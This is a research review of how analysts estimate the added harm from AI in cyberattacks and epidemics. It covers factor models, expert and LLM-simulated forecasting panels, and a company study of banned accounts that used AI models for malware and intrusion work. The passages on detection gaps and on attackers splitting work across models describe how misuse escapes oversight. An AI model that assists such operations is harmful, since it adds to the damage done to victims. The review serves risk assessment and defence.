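The product of the factors is easier to check than each factor. Ten groups making 200 attempts each a year, with a 10% chance of success, would carry out 200 successful attacks. Murray and colleagues cite about 2,500 ransomware attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, or roughly 10,000 a year. Applying their shares for company size, double extortion and method of entry leaves about 460. The model's 200 would be consistent with this if groups of ten carry out a little under half of those attacks. This check uses some of the same percentages as the model, but it doesn't use the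 affiliate count or the attempt rate. It suggests that the model's figure for a world without AI is roughly the right order of magnitude.

### Asking nine experts about AI

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates, with ranges, from specialists. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Experts who accept such an invitation may differ from those who decline, for example by taking AI risk more seriously.

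The experts judged only the ransomware scenario for smaller firms. It has ten factors, and they considered five levels of AI capability for each, so each expert made 50 estimates. For every estimate they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed the results in an online workshop led by superforecasters and gave a second round of estimates. SaferAI estimates that this one scenario cost about 10,000 dollars and took about eight weeks.

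The researchers defined the capability levels with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks for AI. Cybench contains hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The experts assumed that an AI could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and then estimated, for instance, how many ransomware groups there would be if attackers had that AI.

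This is hard because experts at the workshop disagreed about how AI would affect the number of groups and the number of attempts, and neither question can be answered from a puzzle-solving score. Some thought AI would bring in few new groups, because the main obstacle to becoming an affiliate is not technical. LockBit asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and an unknown group has trouble making credible threats. Others expected newcomers to manage without an operator by using old, freely available ransomware code. Some pointed out that AI could enable more attempts by automating the slowest technical work, while others doubted that groups would want the extra police attention.

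The experts disagreed far more about quantities (groups, attempts and damage) than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues note that this is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Two experts who start from a baseline of 70% have little room to disagree about an increase, but one could expect 20 groups and another 200. The factors the experts agreed on least are therefore also the ones that can change the total most.

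The experts' ranges were not a reliable guide to their accuracy either. An expert far from the group's average has reason to be less sure and so give a wider range. The researchers measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert apparently didn't take the baseline into account and gave a figure for the AI-assisted attacker that was a third of it.

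### Experts played by a language model

Murray and colleagues did not have the time or money to repeat this for the other eight scenarios, so they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values.

They tested the method on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates widened the gap, so the two panels' figures for the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. This is expected, since halving each of the three quantities reduces their product to an eighth.

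Researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany have since repeated the exercise with other language models. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave the same questions to panels played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The panels again came close to the humans on probabilities and disagreed about counts. These are the medians after the second round, for an AI that can solve the hardest tasks:

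| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Simulated experts are therefore not always more cautious than human ones. Claude Opus 4.1 expected 13 times as many attempts as the humans did, while GPT-5.1 expected somewhat fewer than the humans. Both models named the same limits, such as police pressure and a saturated market, but drew very different numbers from them, so their written reasons don't explain the difference.

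The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of character. Before discussion, estimates from different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between characters fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Because five characters played by one model are closer to one opinion than to five, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

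Lorenz and Fritz traced one of the disagreements to the wording of a question. The experts' worksheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The human experts took the question about ransoms to mean the payment when a victim does pay. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz made that meaning explicit in the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

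Starting from 165,000 instead of 550,000 makes an estimate 70% lower, the same as the largest gap that Murray and colleagues reported. This may be a coincidence, since they used a different model and different prompts, but the same misreading could well explain part of their gap. If so, their simulated experts were less cautious than their estimates suggested.

Simulated panels do have a good record on one kind of question, estimating how well particular AI systems scored on hacking benchmarks. When Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels' estimates with the true scores, the two models' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. But the panels had access to a table of similar systems' scores, and no comparable table exists for the number of criminal groups. The main advantage of simulated panels is that they are quick and cheap to rerun. Repeating the ransomware study took about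 11 minutes per model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, so a risk assessor can afford to try several models and report how much their estimates vary.

### Uplift by category, and the apparent fall for states

With late-2025 AI, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for OC1 phishing, where the simulated experts thought AI would help write personalised emails and gather information on victims. Otherwise, Murray and colleagues found no clear relation between an attacker's category and the size of the increase. They also found no single factor behind the increases, although the number of attempts per actor was never the largest factor.

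The models' design could hardly have detected a relation between uplift and attacker category, so the result doesn't show that AI helps amateurs and states equally. The two ransomware scenarios share a category and differ in the size of the victim, as do the two sabotage scenarios. No two scenarios have the same victim and method but different attacker categories. An OC1 phishing attack and an OC4 attack on the power grid differ in almost everything, so any effect of the category is mixed up with the effects of the target and the method. In eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates of uplift also come only from simulated experts.

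AI appeared to reduce the risk in the remaining two scenarios, OC5 espionage and ransomware against large firms. The researchers offer two explanations. First, the simulated experts answered that the AI of late 2025 could slow or mislead skilled operators, and several small reductions multiply into a larger one. Second, the simulated experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the averages even where the best guess hardly changed.

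The ransomware count shows how a narrower range can lower an estimate's average without changing the best guess. A common formula for the average adds the lowest value, four times the best guess and the highest value, then divides by six. With a lowest value of 1, a best guess of 10 and a highest value of 40, the average is 13.5, which is above the best guess because the highest value is much further from it than the lowest. If a simulated expert answers 8, 10 and 12 instead, the average is 10, a fall of 26%. If the same happens to all three quantities in a model, the estimated damage falls by 59%, although nobody has predicted fewer groups, fewer attempts or less damage.

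Friction is also a poor reason to expect a lasting fall. An intelligence service that found AI unhelpful could stop using it and be as dangerous as before. The simulated experts acknowledged that an OC5 attacker could probably limit the friction. The apparent fall is best treated as a product of the method, not as evidence that AI makes states less dangerous.

### The AI the models assume

The late-2025 level is a rough estimate. On BountyBench, the best system the researchers knew of was an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, which had found five of the 47 flaws within three tries each. Ranked from easiest to hardest, these were the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. The researchers added up the ranks to get 113, and credited the system with the 14 easiest flaws, whose ranks add up to 105. It had found only two of those 14, and the other three it found were much harder.

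The human experts had judged only five BountyBench tasks, so the researchers set out to use the hardest of those five with a rank below 14, where higher numbers mean harder tasks. They chose a flaw in a program called LibreChat, but gave its rank as 13 in one place and 16 in another. If 16 is correct, their rule would have selected a much easier task, ranked third, for the human estimate.

SaferAI credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with about 20 of 42 Cybench tasks. In the simulated experts' estimates, this corresponded to a task that took the fastest human team 43 minutes. In the estimates from human experts, who had judged fewer levels, it corresponded to a task that took the fastest team 11 minutes. "State of the art" therefore refers to a slightly different AI in each set of estimates.

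Murray and colleagues thought they had probably underestimated the AI of the time, because the BountyBench results were already out of date. As of December 2026, their late-2025 estimates are more than a year old. In that time, Claude has solved every challenge from RAND's hacking trial, and OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical level for cyber capabilities. Neither result is a score on Cybench or BountyBench, so neither can place a 2026 model exactly on the researchers' scale, but the estimates are very likely too low for such a model.

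The models also include estimates for an AI that can solve every task on both benchmarks, and the estimated risk is considerably higher again. The human experts disagreed most at this level, so anyone updating the models for stronger AI has to rely on the least certain estimates. Once an AI has solved every task, the benchmarks also can't measure further progress.

### What the estimates are good for

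Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions until further work has validated them. They think the results can still support comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. That is reasonable within the one scenario that human experts judged. Comparisons between scenarios are riskier, since a defender who compared them and acted on the fall for OC5 espionage would move money away from defending against the strongest attackers.

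The researchers assume that attackers have full use of the AI, without working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. The totals are therefore rough estimates of the damage if all these attackers had this AI and nobody responded, which is closer to a conditional claim than to a forecast of next year's damage. To forecast actual damage, an analyst would also need to estimate the chance that attackers get unrestricted access, which the researchers suggest as a further factor, and how defenders would react.

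SaferAI's researchers argue that the numbers are still worth publishing because other people can correct them. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and the yearly damage figures don't change, somebody can look for the mistake. Because the researchers published each step of their actor count, rather than only a verbal rating such as "moderate", a reader can see that they counted affiliates for only eight of about 80 operators, and can replace the 700 with a better figure.

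Checking the forecasts against events will be harder. No public statistics isolate attacks by groups of ten on firms of a certain size, and if damage doesn't rise, the reason could be better defences or safeguards rather than an error in the estimates. SaferAI compares its work to the first full probabilistic study of American nuclear reactors, which was heavily criticised in 1975 but started a practice that regulators now rely on. The comparison is a reason to be patient with a flawed first attempt, but a weaker reason to expect similar success, because reactor components fail at measurable rates and, unlike attackers, don't adapt when operators improve safety.

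### Fifty small questions or one large one

In an online discussion of the models, a critic argued that it would be better to show experts everything known about a new AI model and ask them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could then consider that profitable attacks attract more attackers, companies spend more on security after heavy losses, and the easiest victims eventually run out. The models' multiplication leaves out these effects, any of which could change the total a great deal.

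The critic also objected to narrow questions because experts agree on them more easily. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The organisers decide that, so a model built this way can reflect the organisers' view while appearing to reflect the experts'.

The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and that older elicitation studies found experts answer them more accurately. With a single broad question, two experts may seem to disagree only because they are imagining different attacks. Estimating each factor separately also shows where the risk comes from, which defenders need to know. But the team conceded that multiplying the factors might cancel the gain in accuracy, and that it had not yet compared the two approaches because of the cost.

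The misread ransom question gives some support to each side. It shows that experts can misunderstand even a narrow question with all the figures in front of them, and that the mistake then carries through to the total. But Lorenz and Fritz could find and correct the mistake only because the question was narrow. If the simulated experts had given a single figure for yearly damage, nobody would have known that some had started from $165,000 and others from $550,000.

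The critic's point about reactions is harder to answer. The experts can allow for some reactions when they estimate the number of groups, since they know that AI makes attacks more profitable. But they estimate each factor only once for each level of AI, and the risk model doesn't let heavy losses in one year change the next year's defences. This may not matter much in the first months after a new AI model appears, but over several years it could matter more than any of the fifty estimates.

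A fair test would ask one panel to estimate the factors in a detailed model and a separate panel to estimate the outcome directly. The outcome should be something that others will later count, such as the number of firms of a given size that ransomware groups list as victims in the following year. SaferAI has said it wants to use both approaches and correct the detailed models against the direct estimates. Where the two disagree, either could be wrong, but reviewers could use the detailed model to find which factors to recheck.

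## Forecasts of harm if a given group of attackers gains a capability

Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the AI governance non-profit GovAI, tried both approaches in a survey, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They broke one kind of cyberattack into factors, asked a panel to estimate them, and asked the same panel to estimate the total. They ask a narrower question than SaferAI does, which is how much more damage to expect if one group of attackers could do something that only the most capable can do now.

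### Three factors and one condition

A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. In 2017, two worms called WannaCry and NotPetya locked or destroyed data on hundreds of thousands of machines. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Both worms used attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that had been leaked shortly before. Halstead and Righetti call such tools "elite exploits", meaning code that can take control of very widely used software without the victim doing anything. They argue that developing one is much harder than building the rest of a destructive worm.

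The forecast multiplies three factors for each group of attackers. Capability is the probability that a member of the group could produce such a worm within a year. Willingness is the probability that at least one member would release it if able to. Damage is the economic cost. The forecast then combines the groups using the formula for the probability of at least one success. It counts only the first major attack of the year, because that attack might lead to better defences or to imitators.

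The forecasts are conditional on a hypothetical study at the end of 2025 finding that access to leading AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. In this scenario, anyone can download the models, which have no safeguards, unless a question states otherwise.

### Who the moderately skilled hackers are

Halstead and Righetti use RAND's categories but, like SaferAI, sort actors by the most demanding operation they can run. A moderately skilled hacker is a lone professional who can run an OC2 operation but nothing more demanding. Each state counts as one actor, however many hacking teams it has. The numbers of actors are themselves survey estimates.

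The percentages below are medians, in the order authors / experts / superforecasters, for a world in which AI doesn't improve further.

| Highest category | Estimated number | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, hobbyists | About 1 million | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% | 99 / 90 / 99% |
| OC2, lone professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% | 85 / 85 / 99% |
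| OC3, experienced teams | 100 to 1,000 | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% | 4 / 60 / 90% |
| OC4, such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% | 4 / 57 / 18% |
| OC5, such as the US and China | About 5 | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% | 3 / 35 / 5% |

The high figures for willingness among lone hackers have some historical support, since individuals regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when worms were easier to make. For OC3 teams, Halstead and Righetti's estimate of 4% is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' 90%. Halstead and Righetti reason that organised criminals avoid the police attention a worm attracts. One Ukrainian group's 2008 worm spread so far that the group never used it for a major attack.

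Part of the disagreement may be about the number of teams, which the willingness question implicitly includes. Suppose there are 500 OC3 teams. If each has a 0.5% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is about 92%. If each has a 0.01% chance, it is about 5%. A respondent who imagined far more teams could also give a much higher answer with the same estimate of each team's willingness. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate factor for the number of actors might have been better.

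Multiplying the medians in each row and combining the rows gives a yearly chance of a destructive worm of about 4% from the authors' answers, 26% from the superforecasters' and 38% from the experts'. These figures are rough because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Halstead and Righetti put the historical rate since 2009 at about 13%. The main source of risk also differs between the three sets of medians. Most of the risk comes from the strongest states in the experts' figures, while OC3 teams and OC4 states each contribute more than twice as much as the strongest states in the superforecasters' figures.

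### Why a quarter of a group is not a one in four chance

The condition should matter most in the OC2 row. If the chance that these hackers can develop an elite exploit rises to 25% and nothing else changes, their yearly chance of an attack rises from almost zero to about 1.7%, using the authors' or the superforecasters' median estimates. Using the experts' medians, it stays at zero, because the experts thought these hackers couldn't do the rest of the work. A change this small can't triple the total, so respondents who expected a large increase probably assumed that the AI would also help with other tasks or other attackers. Some mentioned gains for the stronger groups, and Halstead and Righetti think an AI that can develop elite exploits would probably also be good at writing worms.

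The formula can also understate the effect, because Halstead and Righetti assume for simplicity that everyone in a group is equally capable. Under that assumption, a capability of 25% means a one in four chance that all of them can do it, but the condition is that a quarter of them definitely can.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 40,000 such hackers and one in 10,000 would release a worm if able. The chance that at least one of the 40,000 is willing is about 98%, and multiplying that by the test result of 25% gives about 25%. But if 10,000 of them (25%) can definitely make the worm, the chance that at least one of those 10,000 is willing is about 63%. An analyst who simply multiplied by the test result would get an estimate less than half the correct one.

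### What the panel expected

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get useful predictions from experts and superforecasters. They invited 33 people. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered the first round in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts answered the second, around the end of the year. The experts' medians for capability and willingness come from those four people.

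The direct forecasts of the total come from the first round:

| Median forecast for 2026 | No further AI progress | If the condition is met |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

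The probability roughly triples in both groups, and expected damage rises two- to fivefold, according to Halstead and Righetti's summary. The factor model gives a much smaller increase in damage, roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but it counts only the first attack.

Halstead and Righetti find the panel's starting figures for damage implausible, because the damage from the two worms of 2017 averages only about $1 billion a year when spread over the years since 2009. Very small probabilities of enormous damage may explain much of the excess. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. If such a year cost $5 trillion on average, that chance would add nearly $5 billion to the expected damage, about a third of the experts' $15 billion. Halstead and Righetti put the upper limit for one worm at roughly $150 billion.

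The authors describe all the results as guides to the order of magnitude. The experts were people they could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. The experts had no chance to discuss their answers. Evidence on many of the factors is fragmentary, especially on willingness and on the damage a worst-case worm would do. Where the evidence was unclear, the authors also moved several of their own capability estimates towards the panel's, which explains part of the agreement between the two.

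The numbers are still good enough to help decide whether AI companies should test for this capability, which is the decision Halstead and Righetti mainly have in mind, because testing costs very little compared with even $1 billion a year. Deciding how to release a model found to have the capability is harder. The median respondent in both groups thought that safeguards, or a four-month head start for defenders, would reduce the risk compared with an unrestricted release. But respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some thought four months was too short.

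### What the condition saves, and what it leaves open

An unconditional claim requires numbers for every tier that matters, but a conditional forecast can require fewer because it estimates only the difference that one change makes. If the strongest states cause $500 million of expected damage a year with or without the new capability, that amount cancels when the assessor subtracts the expected damage without the capability from the expected damage with it. The assessor therefore doesn't need to know that amount or the probability that the next attacker is a state.

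The shortcut works only for calculating the difference in risk. Whether the risk "tripled" also depends on the starting level, which includes the risk from every tier. An extra $2 billion a year triples a risk of $1 billion but adds only 20% to a risk of $10 billion. The shortcut also assumes that the new capability doesn't affect the risk from other tiers, and some of the panel thought it would.

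The assessor still has to estimate how many people in the group could use the AI and would want to attack, whether they could manage the remaining steps, how much damage they would do, and how quickly defenders would respond. These estimates often have the weakest evidence behind them, and they include the kind of quantity that SaferAI's experts disagreed on most in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*.

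To turn the result into a forecast of the overall risk, the assessor also needs the chance that the condition comes true. Suppose the yearly risk is 15% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 6% if the condition has a 10% chance of coming true, and 10% if it has a 50% chance. Halstead and Righetti's lower figure doesn't quite fit this calculation, because it applies only if AI stops improving altogether. The panel gave no forecast for the case where AI improves but still falls short of the condition.

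### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute has used the same kind of question for biology. In its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. Participants then considered 13 hypothetical AI capabilities. The experts' median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems.

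The median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. This is strange, because that capability sounds far more dangerous than a high score on a written test. The difference between the two medians may be noise, but the experts don't seem to have distinguished much between very different capabilities. In the influenza scenario, they thought the risk would fall back to 0.4% if AI models were protected against jailbreaks and companies that sell synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders.

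A later survey best shows how much individuals disagree. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk in 2028, this time counting outbreaks that killed 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Both surveys include accidents as well as attacks. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so even the middle half of the estimates spans a 200-fold range.

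Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning that AI hadn't significantly helped novices in the laboratory trial. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of forecasts narrowed a lot. Respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some may have just moved towards the group.

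Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk of an outbreak would be if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median forecast was 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success therefore only about doubled the forecast, which makes sense if most obstacles to an epidemic lie outside the laboratory or if accidents make up much of the risk.

### Errors in both directions

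The laboratory trial showed that forecasters had overestimated what novices could do with AI. Among the 77 forecasters, the virologists were furthest off:

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. These results don't prove that virologists are poor judges of AI, because all the forecasts concern a single trial and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply success by about 1.3, which is closer to the measured ratio of 0.8 than the superforecasters' factor of two. The virologists mainly misjudged how hard the laboratory work is for beginners.

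Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI improves. Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the best team of virologists on the written test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Something similar seems to be happening with elite exploits. In the main text of the worm report, the median forecasts for when AI would meet the condition are 2032 from the experts and 2030 from the superforecasters. The report's summary gives dates a year earlier. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was far better than earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has met the condition, partly because nobody has released a model like Mythos without strong safeguards. But they can't rule out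 that such a release would meet it, and they say the forecasts now look conservative.

The two errors could partly cancel in an unconditional forecast of harm. Someone who expects a capability too late but overestimates how much it will help novices may still arrive at a reasonable total. The errors can't cancel in a conditional forecast, which takes the capability as given and so removes only the first error.

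The forecast tied to the written virology test can be checked without waiting for an epidemic. AI met the condition for which the median expert had forecast a risk of 1.5%, so a later panel should have given a figure near that. Parry and colleagues ran their first survey no earlier than August 2025, and its median was still 0.3%. The two panels contained different mixes of people, and some respondents may not have known about the o3 result. Even so, the median didn't rise fivefold after the condition was met, which is a reason to distrust the original conditional forecast. People may find a capability more alarming when a survey presents it as hypothetical than when a chatbot they already use has it.

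### Why an uneventful year proves so little

Forecasts of 0.005% and 1% are very different, but an outbreak in 2028 is unlikely under both. If none happens, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 99.995% and the second 99%, so the result favours the first by a factor of only 1.01. At that rate, it would take about 300 years without an outbreak for the evidence to favour the lower forecast by 20 to one, whereas a single outbreak would favour the higher forecast by 200 to one.

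Worms are common enough to make this slightly easier. If the experts' 12% and the superforecasters' 5% applied every year, it would take about 40 years without a $10 billion worm to tell them apart to the same standard, and defences and AI would have changed greatly by then.

The conditional forecasts for 2026 can't be scored because their conditions weren't met. No study at the end of 2025 found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits, so the forecasts of 41% and 15% don't apply, regardless of what worms appear in 2026. The forecasts that assumed no further AI progress don't apply either, because AI kept improving.

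Events that lead up to an attack are more common than the attack itself and easier to count. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Nobody will know for certain until 2030 which forecast applies, but a figure of $50 billion for 2026 would count against both. The total doesn't show which tier of attacker caused the losses, and it could rise just because more victims report them.

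Such questions also need exact wording. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because the models were already out, but it would have counted if the question hadn't been limited to initial releases.

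Accuracy on intermediate events may not carry over to rare ones. Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters on 12 questions about the laboratory trial and selected the 15 most accurate. This group's median forecast of an outbreak was 0.18%, not far below the whole panel's 0.3%, and the middle half of its forecasts still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. These questions mostly test whether someone understands beginners in a laboratory, but a forecast of an outbreak also depends on how many people would want to cause one.

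Questions closer to the attack would be more useful. For example, Halstead and Righetti had an AI model go through a Google database of previously unknown software flaws that attackers had used. In this preliminary analysis, about four elite exploits were discovered between 2020 and 2024, and about five in 2025 alone. They came from states, commercial spyware companies and one champion hacker, and none from the OC1 or OC2 groups. Forecasters could predict next year's count and which groups will be responsible. The list misses exploits that nobody has discovered, but an elite exploit from an ordinary lone hacker would be evidence that the condition is coming true, possibly before anyone releases a worm.

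## What records of real misuse show about attacker types

Forecasts of worms and epidemics are hard to check because such events are rare. Smaller attacks that use AI are much more common, and AI companies have records of many of them because their logs contain the requests attackers send. If analysts could sort these attackers into tiers and count them, they could measure the distribution of attacker types instead of guessing it.

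### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

The largest published study of this kind comes from Anthropic's staff. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because the records were detailed enough to match each user's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of hackers' methods that SaferAI also used.

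The records cover 13,873 actions and 482 techniques. Most of the work was preparation. AI was used to write malware by 560 accounts (67%), while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Maximum points | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's threat profile | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection, links to known threats |
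| The model's contribution | 35 | A model able to give the help requested, and a tool that lets it act automatically |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential harm from the AI's part in the operation |

The average score was 46.8. Guru and colleagues also sorted the scores into low, medium, high and critical risk. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. One account reached 100. It belonged to a suspected state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to run a spying campaign against several countries, with people making only a few of the decisions.

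Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI, that they are using it for riskier work, and that an attacker's skill is now a poor guide to how much AI helps. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The group that scored 100 used 30, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. The group stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack.

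### What the scores measure

Skill is only one input to one part of the risk score, so a beginner who gets a lot of help from the model can score higher than an expert who gets little. The risk levels therefore don't correspond to attacker tiers, and the shares of 33.5% and 56.1% don't show how many of the attackers were amateurs, criminals or spies.

The scores aren't probabilities either. Risk formulas usually multiply their factors, so a zero anywhere makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want to know which accounts deserve attention. Someone who has built working malware but hasn't yet used it might score 35, 35 and 0, which add up to 70 but multiply to zero. They accept that the scores therefore don't predict whether an attack will succeed, so an average of 46.8 doesn't mean a 46.8% chance of success.

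Guru and colleagues mention that better detection may have contributed to the rise between the two halves of the year. A more capable model can also receive more points for its contribution, so the same person making the same requests could score higher in the second half. That would be a real increase in danger, but not evidence of a different type of attacker. A rising share also doesn't show that the number of attackers is growing, because the share of medium-risk accounts would rise even if low-risk users left for another company's model.

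The weak correlation with skill also calls for caution. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tools, and errors in those grades would make any real relation look weaker. The way accounts were selected could also make it look weaker. If unskilled users were included mainly because they did something alarming, while skilled users could be included for their skill alone, the unskilled users in the study would be more dangerous than unskilled users in general.

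Anthropic uses the results to improve its detection systems, and the scores suit that purpose. For a risk estimate, it is safest to treat the study's count as a lower limit. At least 832 accounts misused one company's models for cyberattacks in a year, although one attacker can hold several accounts.

### From detected attackers to all attackers

The accounts are a sample of the attackers Anthropic caught on its own services and had enough detail to study. Attackers who are good at hiding are less likely to be among them. To see how much this can matter, suppose 1,000 attackers use a company's models in a year.

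| Tier | True share | Number | Chance of detection | Detected | Share of those detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 90% | 900 | 50% | 450 | 98% |
| Skilled attackers | 9% | 90 | 10% | 9 | 2% |
| State attackers | 1% | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.02% |

The company's records would make state attackers look about 46 times rarer than they are. If it knew each tier's detection rate, it could correct for this by dividing the number of attackers detected in that tier by the rate. The 450 detected novices would give the true total of 900, and the nine detected skilled attackers would give the true total of 90.

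The correction fails for states even when the rates are known exactly. With ten state attackers and a 1% chance of detecting each, there is about a 90% chance that the company finds none, and dividing zero by 1% gives zero. If it finds one, the corrected number is 100, which is ten times too high. There would have to be about 100,000 attackers, in the same proportions, for the company to expect to detect ten from states.

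A company doesn't know its detection rates, because it can count the attackers it caught but not the ones it missed. It could estimate the rates for the lower tiers by paying people of known skill to misuse its models and seeing how many it catches. It could also compare its own list of operations with one that outsiders made independently. If the outsiders' list had 20 operations that used its models and the company had already found five of them, its estimated detection rate would be roughly 25%. That estimate is probably too high, because outsiders and the company are both more likely to notice careless attackers.

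Detection rates for state attacks are probably very low, since national security experts told RAND that most highly resourced state attacks never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by the advanced, persistent groups typical of states go undiscovered for years. A count for the past year will therefore miss operations discovered only later.

Unlike a victim, an AI company can see an attacker's requests while the attack is still in preparation. Anthropic has caught several groups with suspected links to states this way. But a state can also run a model on its own computers, where no outside company can see the requests, and the states with the most resources can do this most easily.

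Ordinary criminals can also split their work between models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike traced attacks on South Korean banks to someone who had used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. None of the companies behind these models would see the whole operation in its own logs. Other criminals steal paying customers' access keys, so the attack appears in the records under the customer's name.

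### Attackers who exceeded their tier

Even a complete list of attackers would be hard to sort into tiers, because AI gives some people abilities that their tier is assumed to lack. Three cases from 2026 show this.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill. Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's investigators judged that this would once have taken a significantly larger and more skilled team. The attacker used AI to write the attack plans and custom tools, and there were so many tools that they looked like the work of a well-funded development group.

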